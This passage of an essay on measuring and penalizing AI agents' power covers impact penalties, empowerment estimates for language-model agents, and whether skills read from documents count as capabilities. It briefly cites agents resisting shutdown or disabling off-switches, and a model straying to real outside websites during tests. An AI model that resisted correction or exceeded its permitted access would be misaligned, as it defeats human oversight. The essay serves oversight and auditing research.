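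Suppose there are eight auxiliary goals for the workshop, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching a different room. The penalty for reading the manual then depends on what the agent is assumed to know when the Q-values are calculated, and on whether it could read the manual later.

| Situation | Penalty ÷ scale | Charge with λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| The Q-values already include the right code | 0 | 0 |
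| The code is unknown, and the manual will stay on the shelf | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| The code is unknown, and this is the only chance to read | 7 | 4.7 |

In the last row, reading raises the agent's chance of reaching each room from 1/8 to 1. The eight increases of 7/8 add up to 7, and the scale is eight times 1/8, or 1. If the job gives a reward of 1, as in most of the experiments, the agent would do better not to read the manual. In the middle row, doing nothing only delays the reading by one step, so almost nothing changes.

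Turner and colleagues deliberately penalize gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being shut down becomes more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than one that accepts shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from resisting correction. Such a penalty would not discourage it from reading a manual either. A designer who wants to allow reading but discourage resistance would need another way to distinguish the two kinds of gain.

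A one-step comparison can also miss a gain that matters only later. Suppose someone will remove the manual in five steps. An agent that does nothing now can still read it at the next step, so reading it now incurs almost no penalty, even though it gives the agent a code that it could not get after the manual is removed. Turner and colleagues found the same problem with an agent that could disable its off-switch two steps before a shutdown. They fix this by simulating several steps of doing nothing after each option. By the end of that simulation the manual would be gone, so reading it would incur a substantial penalty.

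The agents in these experiments also had to learn their Q-values over 6,000 practice episodes, acting at random in the first 4,000. In a workshop whose code never changed, they would probably find the code by trial and error, and the manual would add nothing. If the code changed every time, they could learn that reading helps, but only if their description of the state included what they had read. If it described only the building, the state would look the same after reading the manual as after doing nothing, so the penalty would be zero. For a language-model agent, the developer would therefore have to count the context as part of the state.

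Nobody can calculate exact Q-values for such an agent working in an ordinary office. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: it needs exact Q-values, it has no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper's own method allows other scoring functions instead and adjusts λ during use to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes within a limit. Whether such a penalty would apply to reading depends on whether the chosen score changes with what the agent has read.

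### What the agent actually does

The alternative is to drop the assumption of perfect play and measure the information between the choices that the agent really makes and their results. Suppose it picks rooms at random. With the manual it always gets in and reaches each of the eight rooms equally often, which gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Without the manual, it stays outside 7/8 of the time and reaches each room 1/64 of the time, which gives

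(7/8) log₂ (8/7) + 8 × (1/64) log₂ 64 = 0.17 + 0.75 = 0.92 bits

The figure of 0.92 is higher than the 0.375 bits of empowerment with the code unknown, even though empowerment is supposed to be a maximum. The difference arises because the measure behind the 0.92 counts lucky guesses as influence. Someone who knows the right code can tell from the agent's entry whether it will get in, and that is worth 0.54 bits, although the agent itself can't tell.

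The measure can also be zero for a capable agent. This happens if the agent has the manual but always goes to room 3, because actions that never vary carry no information. A tester has to give the agent varied goals to get a useful figure.

Another approach is to ask how likely the agent is to get what it wants. With the manual, its chance of reaching a named room is 1, and without it the chance is 1/8. Heitzig and Potham built a measure from such probabilities, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues restate it:

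I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

C(s, g) is the probability that the agent attains goal g from state s if it pursues g, with an optional discount for delay. The sum covers all the goals under consideration. In the original, the exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which favours an agent that reliably attains a few goals over one that might attain many. With ζ set to 2 and the eight rooms as goals, the workshop agent scores 3 with the manual and −3 without it. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure for a person assisted by a robot, but the formula works for any agent that pursues goals.

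Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also define "goal revelation", which is how many bits an observer would learn about the agent's goal from watching where it goes. They prove that goal revelation can't exceed the information from the agent's actual choices, and that this information can't exceed empowerment. The table shows their three quantities for an agent whose goal is a randomly chosen room. In the last column, the manual has the right code but a faulty floor plan that directs the agent to the wrong room every time.

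| Measure | No manual | Correct manual | Faulty floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Information from actual choices (bits) | 0.92 | 3 | 3 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0.375 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of reaching the wanted room | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

All three information measures have the same values whether the manual is correct or faulty, because the agent still ends up in a different room for each goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any reshuffling of goals and outcomes. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated, but the same state scored highest on them only about half the time.

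Measuring the chance of success also has a weakness, because the score depends on a policy that someone has to supply. In Heitzig and Potham's set-up, the policy comes from the robot's model of the person. If an auditor's model of the workshop agent includes the code, the agent scores 3 even if it has never seen the manual. Running the real agent avoids this problem, but the score then applies only to the context in which the auditor ran it.

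Measures of actual behaviour therefore include acquired skills, but they don't show where a skill came from. An agent scores 3 bits whether it has the code in its weights or reads it from its prompt.

### Estimates for language-model agents

A workshop with nine outcomes is easy to calculate, but a website is not. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method for agents that read and write text. They estimate what they call effective empowerment:

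𝓔(π) = E[I(aₜ; s* | sₜ)]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the action the agent takes there, and s* is a state a random number of steps later, with fewer steps more likely. The average covers the states the agent visits. The formula contains no maximum, and the policy depends on the agent's prompt, which may include instructions, memories and written reasoning. Anything the agent has read can therefore affect the score.

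Counting outcomes doesn't work well with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, works as follows:

1. The researchers collect hundreds of runs, and a language model turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers.
2. A network learns to pick out the later observation that really followed the current one, from a set that also contains observations from other runs.
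3. It learns to do the same when it also has the agent's action.
4. The estimate is the average amount by which knowing the action raises the score of the right observation.

In two small text games, the estimates ranked states much as the exact calculation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. One game involved moving around a grid with boxes in the way, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods.

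Song and colleagues then varied the agents' prompts. When they removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents see their last three responses raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Average rewards generally moved in the same direction. So the measure responds to the context even when the weights are unchanged. But the agents already had the rules of both games in their prompts, and each observation gave the full position, so the added memory and reasoning probably helped them use the rules rather than learn new ones.

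The researchers also tested agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment in all four types of task. In three of them, estimated empowerment rose with reward, which was lower for slower successes. The shopping tasks showed no such relationship. The researchers suspect that reasoning about prices limited the agents there more than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and task type, the rank correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was only 0.39. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then.

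Several results show how the estimate can mislead:

- On the simulated Reddit site, about 40% of the runs by one Qwen model wandered off to outside websites, including the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment, though it was doing the tasks badly.
- In a customer-service test for a shop, the smaller Qwen models scored higher than the larger ones because they made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages.
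- On Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded slightly more often than GPT-4o (17% against 14%), but its estimate was 0.39 bits against 0.71. It usually took longer to finish.

In the shop, as with the lucky guesses at the workshop door, varied but uninformed actions produce varied results. An agent that fails in many ways can therefore look more powerful than one that always fails the same way.

The estimator can also give negative values, although true mutual information is never negative, and training it with a limited number of comparison observations can bias its estimates. When the researchers had a model reword the Tower of Hanoi positions, the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, while the true value was 0.295. The argument linking effective empowerment to success across many goals assumes that the agent can reach every state and that its possible goals are spread evenly over all states.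 Song and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, a serious omission for an agent that can send email.

Their closest equivalent to reading a manual is an experiment with passwords. They removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a page with the username and password, go to the login form and type them in. (The agents' standard instructions, printed in an appendix, include that page's address, so finding it may not have been hard.)

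| Agent | Runs | Successful logins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no memory | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with memory of one step | 182 | 137 |
| GPT-4o-mini with memory of one step | 182 | 0 |

The estimator scored typing valid login details higher than typing invalid ones, with averages of 0.268 and −0.094 bits. The difference was clear for passwords alone, but it wasn't statistically significant for usernames, because only 22 of them were invalid. Song and colleagues suggest using such scores to watch for agents that gain access to restricted areas, without listing every kind of access in advance.

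That might work less well on an agent that never makes a mistake. The score for a single action compares what follows it with what usually follows in that state. In the workshop, if an agent guesses at random and the score depends only on whether it gets in, the right code scores 3 bits and a wrong one 0.19. If an agent has read the manual and always enters the right code, the entry scores zero, because that agent always gets in. In the password experiment, GPT-4o typed 265 invalid passwords and 244 valid ones, so the estimator had plenty of failures to compare with the successes. To monitor a more reliable agent, a firm might need to include runs by agents that lack the password.

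The login results also show why credit for an acquired skill is hard to divide. GPT-4o logged in 75% of the time with one step of memory and never without it, which suggests that the skill came from the text it carried over from the previous page. But GPT-4o-mini had the same memory and the same page, and it never logged in. Removing the memory or substituting the weaker model lowered the success rate by 75 percentage points. If an auditor credited the memory and the stronger model with 75 points each, the credit would add up to 150 points for a 75-point result.

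## The argument over capability and held resource

An auditor could avoid giving 150 points of credit for a 75-point result by deciding in advance how to classify a skill that an agent reads from a document. The skill might be a capability, because the agent can now perform the task, or a held resource, because the agent loses the skill when it loses the document. It might also be a joint product of the document's content and the model's ability to use it. Philosophers and political theorists have long argued over similar questions about people. Applying their distinctions to software takes some inference, but it helps clarify the disagreement.

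### Why it might be a capability

After the firm's invoice agent read the manual for the door locks, it could write a command that opened a door. People who rely on that door care much more about whether the agent can open it than about whether the command language is in its weights or its context. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. By that standard, the agent has the capability for the rest of the session.

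The agent loses the skill when the session ends, but many human abilities also depend on conditions. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, imagines four people who can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, because he places the cards in an imaginary palace he has built around it. Margot can use any music. Official memory competitions are usually held in silence, and a test in silence would detect no ability in any of the four.

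Kittle concludes that "able to memorize a pack of cards" doesn't pick out a useful ability until someone states the circumstances for assessing it. A person can have the ability even when those circumstances are absent. Marvin, for example, is able to memorize a pack *with music playing* even when no music is playing. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.1 was able to translate Kalamang *with the grammar and sentences in its prompt* before anyone gave it either. An empty context is one possible test condition for a language model, but there is no special reason to treat it as the normal one.

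This might seem to make abilities too easy to have, since even a weak tennis player is "able" to beat a champion who is ill, hobbled and under anaesthetic. Kittle accepts that this is a real ability, but a different one from being able to beat a champion. Narrow abilities can also matter. A nervous learner who can drive only on wide, straight, empty roads in good weather can still help a friend move boxes under those conditions. Similarly, an agent that can open one brand of lock with one manual is a concern for a firm that has both.

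An ability also seems to count when it depends on a tool. Kittle quotes a man whose wife has crippled hands and writes by touching a sensitive computer keyboard with a wand. He describes her as able to write, although she couldn't without the computer.

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it where other people would search their memory. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can easily use it and trusts what he finds there. Text in a model's context is at least as close to the model as the notebook is to Otto, since the network combines it with the weights at every step. A manual in a folder that the agent has never opened is less close than that. But Otto's case concerns beliefs, such as where a museum is, and extending it to skills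 takes a further argument. Critics also object that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it.

### Why it might be a resource

The opposing view starts from the ordinary idea that an ability is a lasting feature of whoever has it. Kittle describes what philosophers call general abilities as "learned, stable properties of an individual", which a person keeps even without a chance to use them. The philosopher Alfred Mele, for example, says that he is able to golf, but not just now, because his office is too small to hold a golf course. The invoice agent could open the door on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, though its weights had not changed. On the resource view, the manual gave the agent an opportunity, which is what Mele lacks in his office.

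Lack of knowledge can limit what someone can do in the same way. In Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility*, Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Intuitively, she can't open it, even though her fingers could turn the dial to the right numbers. If someone hands her the combination on a slip of paper, she can open the safe, but it would be strange to say she has become more talented. She now has a slip of paper that she could lose or sell, and the safe's owner has good reason to get it back.

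The comparison works less well for a skill in the strong sense. Maisy only has to copy a number, whereas an agent with a manual has to work out which rules apply and combine them into a command that may not appear in the manual.

In *Power* (1987), Peter Morriss argued that it is a mistake to reduce a power to the resources behind it, which he called the vehicle fallacy. Whisky can make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is only the vehicle of that power. Similarly, counting an army's tanks would overestimate its power if none of its soldiers could drive them. An auditor who scores an AI agent by its stored manuals risks the same error.

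Dowding (2008) replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that this is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally. The power that money gives someone, for instance, depends on how much other people have. Similarly, the value of a manual depends on who reads it, who else has read it, and what the reader has access to. This answers Morriss's objection but somewhat weakens the resource view, because an auditor who values a manual by what a particular model can do with it is also measuring the model.

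Measuring an agent's power relative to others also changes the question slightly, from what the agent can do to what advantage it has. If all the other tenants in a building know the door code, a tenant who learns it gains no advantage over them but can now open the door. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that power over people is always a power to do something. An auditor would therefore do well to establish what an agent can do before asking what advantage this gives it.

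### Why it might be both

CL-bench, the benchmark of unfamiliar manuals and rule systems, assumes that the context supplies new knowledge and the model has to learn and apply it. Dou and colleagues criticize earlier work on context engineering (selecting and organizing what goes into a prompt) for concentrating on what to provide and overlooking whether the model can learn from it. They don't say whether the resulting skill should be credited to the model or the context. But GPT-5.1 solved almost none of the tasks without their contexts, and models given the same contexts scored quite differently, which suggests that neither the context nor the model is sufficient alone.

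Morriss's distinction between *ability* and *ableness* suits this view. An ability is what someone could do in suitable conditions, while ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. A cook with no kitchen has the ability to make an omelette but not the ableness. The invoice agent had the ability to learn a command language from a manual on Monday, and it gained the ableness to write door commands on Tuesday because the manual was then in its context.

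It is less obvious that the agent was unable to open the door on Monday. The manual was already on a drive the agent could read, so the agent was perhaps a minute away from writing a valid command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates competence ("She can understand French") from potentiality ("She can understand French provided she takes classes") and from opportunity ("She can understand French now that she's awake"). Learning French takes a person years, so few people would confuse someone who could learn it with someone who speaks it. An agent's equivalent of the classes may take seconds. Whether the agent was able to open the door on Monday therefore depends on how much time the auditor allows, which is rarely an issue with people.

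The main objection to the joint view is that it applies to every ability, since even a pianist needs a piano. If so, calling a skill joint doesn't help a firm decide whether to delete a file or replace a model. A defender can answer that documents and models are unusually easy to separate. An experimenter can give one document to two models, or two documents to one model, and measure the difference, which is rarely possible with a pianist's training and talent.

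### Removal, transfer and withholding

Someone who wants a firmer answer about whether a skill is a capability or a held resource could check whether the agent keeps the skill without the material, whether others gain the skill when they receive the material, and who can withhold the material.

In the removal test, a tester deletes the manual, starts a new session and repeats the task. If the agent fails, the skill looks like a resource, and by this test GPT-4.1's Kalamang was mostly a resource. But the woman who writes with a wand would also fail if someone took her computer away. The result also depends on timing, because the agent can keep writing commands while the manual's text is in its context, or longer if it has saved notes. Removal therefore measures how durable a skill is, which a firm needs to know, but a skill doesn't have to be permanent to be a capability.

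One test is **transfer**, in which a tester gives the material to another agent. If the skill were simply a resource, the recipient should gain all of it, as someone who receives a banknote gains all of its value. Documents often fail this test. In the login experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the same page of login details as GPT-4o but never logged in. However, a violin is a resource even though most people who receive one can't play it, so incomplete transfer doesn't prove that a skill is a capability. Software capabilities can also be transferred. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights gets the model's ability to use French.

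In the **withholding** test, a tester asks who could stop the agent from using the skill, and how. The skill is a resource if an administrator can do this by locking a file, and a capability if it would take retraining or shutting down the model. This is the most useful test for choosing controls, because the answer identifies a person and an action. However, the answer changes with the agent's surroundings. Aycock and colleagues have published their Kalamang data, and the dictionary is online. A firm could withhold this material from an agent on a sealed network, but deleting its own copy would achieve little if the agent could search the web. The skill would then change from a resource into something close to a capability, even though the model and the book had stayed the same.

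The tests can also give conflicting results for a single skill. Suppose the agent summarises the lock manual and saves the summary as a skill file. The agent keeps the skill when the manual is removed, which suggests a capability, but other agents gain the skill when they receive the file, which suggests a held resource. Whether the firm can withhold the skill depends on whether it knows where the copies are. The tests are therefore more useful for describing a skill than for classifying it.

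### Two models with the same sentences

Only the joint view predicts that two models may perform equally well without a document but very differently with it. Aycock and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on translation from Kalamang into English. The scores are in chrF++, and the gains are differences between the published scores.

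| Material in the prompt | Gemini | Llama | Gemini's gain | Llama's gain | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 12.5 | – | – | – |
| The book's explanations | 27.5 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Word list | 27.9 | 20.8 | 15.2 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| The book's sentence pairs | 33.1 | 22.9 | 20.4 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| The book's pairs, 400 more and the word list | 46.6 | 31.3 | 33.9 | 18.8 | 15.1 |

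An auditor who tested the models with empty contexts would find them almost equally bad at Kalamang. When the models are given the same sentence pairs and word list, Gemini leads by 15.3 points. Some of this lead could come from general skill at English or at following instructions, but Gemini had the same skills without the material and led by only 0.2 points.

Replacing Llama with Gemini and adding the material raises the score by 34.1 points in total, from 12.5 to 46.6. Changing only the model adds 0.2 points, and adding only the material adds 18.8. That leaves 15.1 points, which appear only when Gemini has the material. Statisticians call this an interaction:

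interaction = (46.6 − 12.7) − (31.3 − 12.5) = 33.9 − 18.8 = 15.1

So 15.1 of the 33.9 points that Gemini gained come from the combination. This is an inference from the results, since Aycock and colleagues were not trying to divide credit between models and documents, but it is fairly good evidence for the joint view. The explanations show this even better than the sentence pairs, because they raised Gemini's score by 14.8 points and Llama's by only 1.8. An inventory that gave this text a single value would be badly wrong for at least one of the two models.

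The remaining 18.8 points depend on the choice of Llama for comparison, so they aren't a fixed share that belongs to the material. Compared with a model that started at the same level and learned nothing from the prompt, Gemini's entire 33.9-point gain would come from the interaction. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the total by averaging what each part adds over every order of adding them. The material adds 18.8 points if it comes before the change of model and 33.9 if it comes after, an average of 26.35. The change of model adds 15.3 or 0.2, an average of 7.75. The two averages add up to 34.1, so no points are counted twice. In the login experiment, the same method would give the memory and the stronger model 37.5 points each instead of 75, assuming that GPT-4o-mini would also have failed without memory. The equal split of the interaction is a convention and doesn't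 show how the models work.

The arithmetic also treats all chrF++ points as equal, which isn't strictly true. A rise from 12 to 22 may represent less improvement in translation than a rise from 35 to 45, since any two English sentences are likely to share some character sequences by chance. Because the two models start almost level, nearly any rescaling that preserved the order of the scores would still show Gemini gaining more, though the size of the difference would change.

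Translation into Kalamang is harder to interpret because the models start from different scores. With the pairs and the word list, Gemini rose from 11.0 to 40.7 and Llama from 2.7 to 13.8. Gemini gained more points (29.7 against 11.1), but Llama gained more in proportion, since its score grew about fivefold while Gemini's less than quadrupled. From these figures alone, an auditor couldn't say which model made better use of the material without first choosing whether to compare points or proportions.

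"The power to use a document" consists of several things, including a context window large enough to hold the document. The complete grammar book didn't fit in Llama's window, so it was a resource that model couldn't use.

### Counting a gain once

An auditor who lists capabilities and resources separately can count the same gain twice or miss it. The Kalamang material adds 33.9 points to Gemini's score. If the auditor records 33.9 points for the material and another 33.9 for a new translation skill, the total is 67.8, twice the actual gain. If the auditor instead tests Gemini with an empty context and lists only its permissions, the record includes a score of 12.7 and read access to a drive, but not the gain.

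Real data show a milder version of double counting. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama on the book's sentence pairs, after which it scored 23.0 into English with nothing in its prompt. The ordinary Llama scored 22.9 with the same pairs in its prompt. Measured separately against the starting score of 12.5, training was worth 10.5 points and prompting 10.4. Adding both gains to 12.5 gives a predicted score of 33.4, but the fine-tuned model with the pairs in its prompt scored only 26.9. The sum is 6.5 points too high because both methods supply much of the same help. (The comparison is rough, since the fine-tuned model started from the base version of Llama, while the other was the version trained to follow instructions.)

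The simplest remedy is to test the agent and the material together and count the result once. The material should stay on the list of holdings, because it may help with other tasks and the agent might send it to someone else, but it shouldn't have a score of its own for the tested task. If one Gemini agent passed the Kalamang material to another, there would be two translators, and counting both would be correct.

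Parietti argues that theorists mistakenly treat power as an observable object, when it is really a condition under which certain things are possible. This may explain why the two lists cause so much trouble. If Parietti is right, an agent's power needn't be an item on either list. The lists record the weights, documents and permissions, and the auditor then has to find out what they make possible together.

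### Reporting three figures

Auditors could stop looking for the right list and report each important skill under three conditions: with nothing for the agent to read, with what it holds, and with what it could obtain. This proposal draws on the arguments about ability and opportunity and is not an established auditing practice.

The Kalamang results can fill in such a report. Suppose a firm's drive contains the word list and the agent could find all the sentence pairs on the web.

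| Condition | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Bare: an instruction and no material | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Held: the word list on the drive | 27.9 | 20.8 |
| Obtainable: the word list and all the sentence pairs | 46.6 | 31.3 |

Each gap between the figures matters to a different decision. Blocking the web should keep the Gemini agent's score near 27.9. Deleting the word list as well should lower it to 12.7, if the agent has kept no copy. Deleting the word list while leaving the web open might not lower the score at all. We couldn't distinguish these cases from a single score, whether from the bare model or from the best available prompt.

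People could also use the figures without agreeing on whether the skill is a capability, since at least some of their disagreement is about labels. *Power and Luck* (2012) describes the related question of whether political theorists who are unlikely to agree on the legitimacy of the powerful can still share an analysis of who has power.

The obtainable figure is the hardest to define. An agent with web access could find a wide range of material, and one with a budget could buy more or hire an expert. Without a limit, any agent that can copy text counts as "able" to pass any exam whose answers are online, which is the same problem as in the example of the ill and hobbled tennis champion. The auditor would have to set a limit, such as an hour of searching, ten dollars and no new accounts, and publish it beside the score. Dowding makes a similar point about fragility. When people call an object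 fragile, they usually have in mind the temperatures at which they handle it, but a scientific definition would have to specify the temperature.

A tester also has to choose between giving the agent the material and making the agent find it. Dou and colleagues complain that benchmarks in which models fetch their own information rarely distinguish a failure to find it from a failure to learn from it. Giving the agent the material shows what it could do after a successful search, while making it search shows whether it finds the material. For a dangerous skill, an auditor would probably want both tests, because a better search tool could quickly close the gap between their results.

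The figures won't always rise from one condition to the next. Llama scored 23.6 when translating Guarani into English with nothing in its prompt, but 11.8 with the examples from a Guarani grammar. Aycock and colleagues report that with the book material Llama often failed to put its translation on the first line, the only line they scored. An agent that can choose what to read could ignore the grammar, so for a worst-case estimate the obtainable figure should be the best score with any material within reach, or with none.

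Logs of past behaviour can't replace these tests. Political theorists use the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of recognizing power only when someone visibly exercises it. Parietti notes that we can observe a person's capacity to play music only when they play, yet the capacity is distinct from the playing. Similarly, an agent that has never sent a command to a door lock may be able to send one but have had no reason to.

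The main drawback is that testing three conditions takes at least three times as many runs, and the obtainable condition may need many more because the tester has to try different documents. Few firms would do this for every skill. It makes most sense for skills that could cause serious harm, and for skills where reading is likely to make a large difference.

### What a power penalty does to reading

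A developer who penalizes an agent for gaining power has to decide which of these figures to base the penalty on. The choice determines whether the agent has a reason to avoid reading its own documentation.

A penalty on the agent's score without material in its context leaves the agent free to read, but it misses anything the agent learns from that material. The Gemini agent could therefore go from 12.7 to 46.6 without incurring a larger penalty.

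A penalty on the held figure covers that gain, but it can make the agent worse at its job. Suppose an agent does 60% of its jobs correctly from memory and 90% after reading the relevant manual, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct job. Reading the manual then raises its average reward by 0.3 per job. If the penalty for the added skill is more than 0.3 per job, the agent does better by not reading, and it gets 30 more jobs in every 100 wrong. The developer might accept this for a manual on door locks, but is unlikely to accept it for the manual on processing invoices.

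Discouraging reading can also make an agent more dangerous, because manuals contain safety rules as well as commands. In the drone task from CL-bench, the manual required an airspace request before a flight. An agent that avoided the manual because of the penalty might still guess a takeoff command, since such commands tend to have obvious names, but it would be less likely to guess that it had to request airspace first.

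A penalty on the obtainable figure avoids much of this. If a manual is already within the agent's reach, reading it hardly changes what the agent could obtain, so the penalty is small, as it was in the workshop when the manual stayed on the shelf. The penalty would apply to actions that extend the agent's reach, such as opening an account, getting wider permissions, or copying a file that the firm was about to delete. These actions are closer to what people usually mean by seeking power.

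But this penalty depends on an estimate of everything the agent could learn, which is hard to make even once and harder to repeat at every step of training. It also doesn't protect against material that the agent could reach from the start. If the lock manual is on the drive, the agent can read it with almost no penalty, so the firm has to decide what belongs on the drive before the agent starts work. An agent that begins with full web access may already have an obtainable figure so high that there is little further increase to penalize.

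Another option is to restrict how an agent can use a skill instead of what it can read. Kittle points out that a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport whether or not they can fill in the form correctly. Similarly, an agent with network access to the door locks has the opportunity to operate them before it has read the manual, but not the ability. A firm might have left that access in place because the agent failed Monday's test. It would be safer to set permissions as if the agent had already read every document within its reach. Without access to the locks, the agent could read the manual freely and still be unable to operate them.

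That argument works only for skills that an agent needs a separate connection to use. An agent that has read a manual on door locks still needs access to a lock, but one that has read a manual on deceiving people needs only to send messages, which most agents have to do as part of their job.
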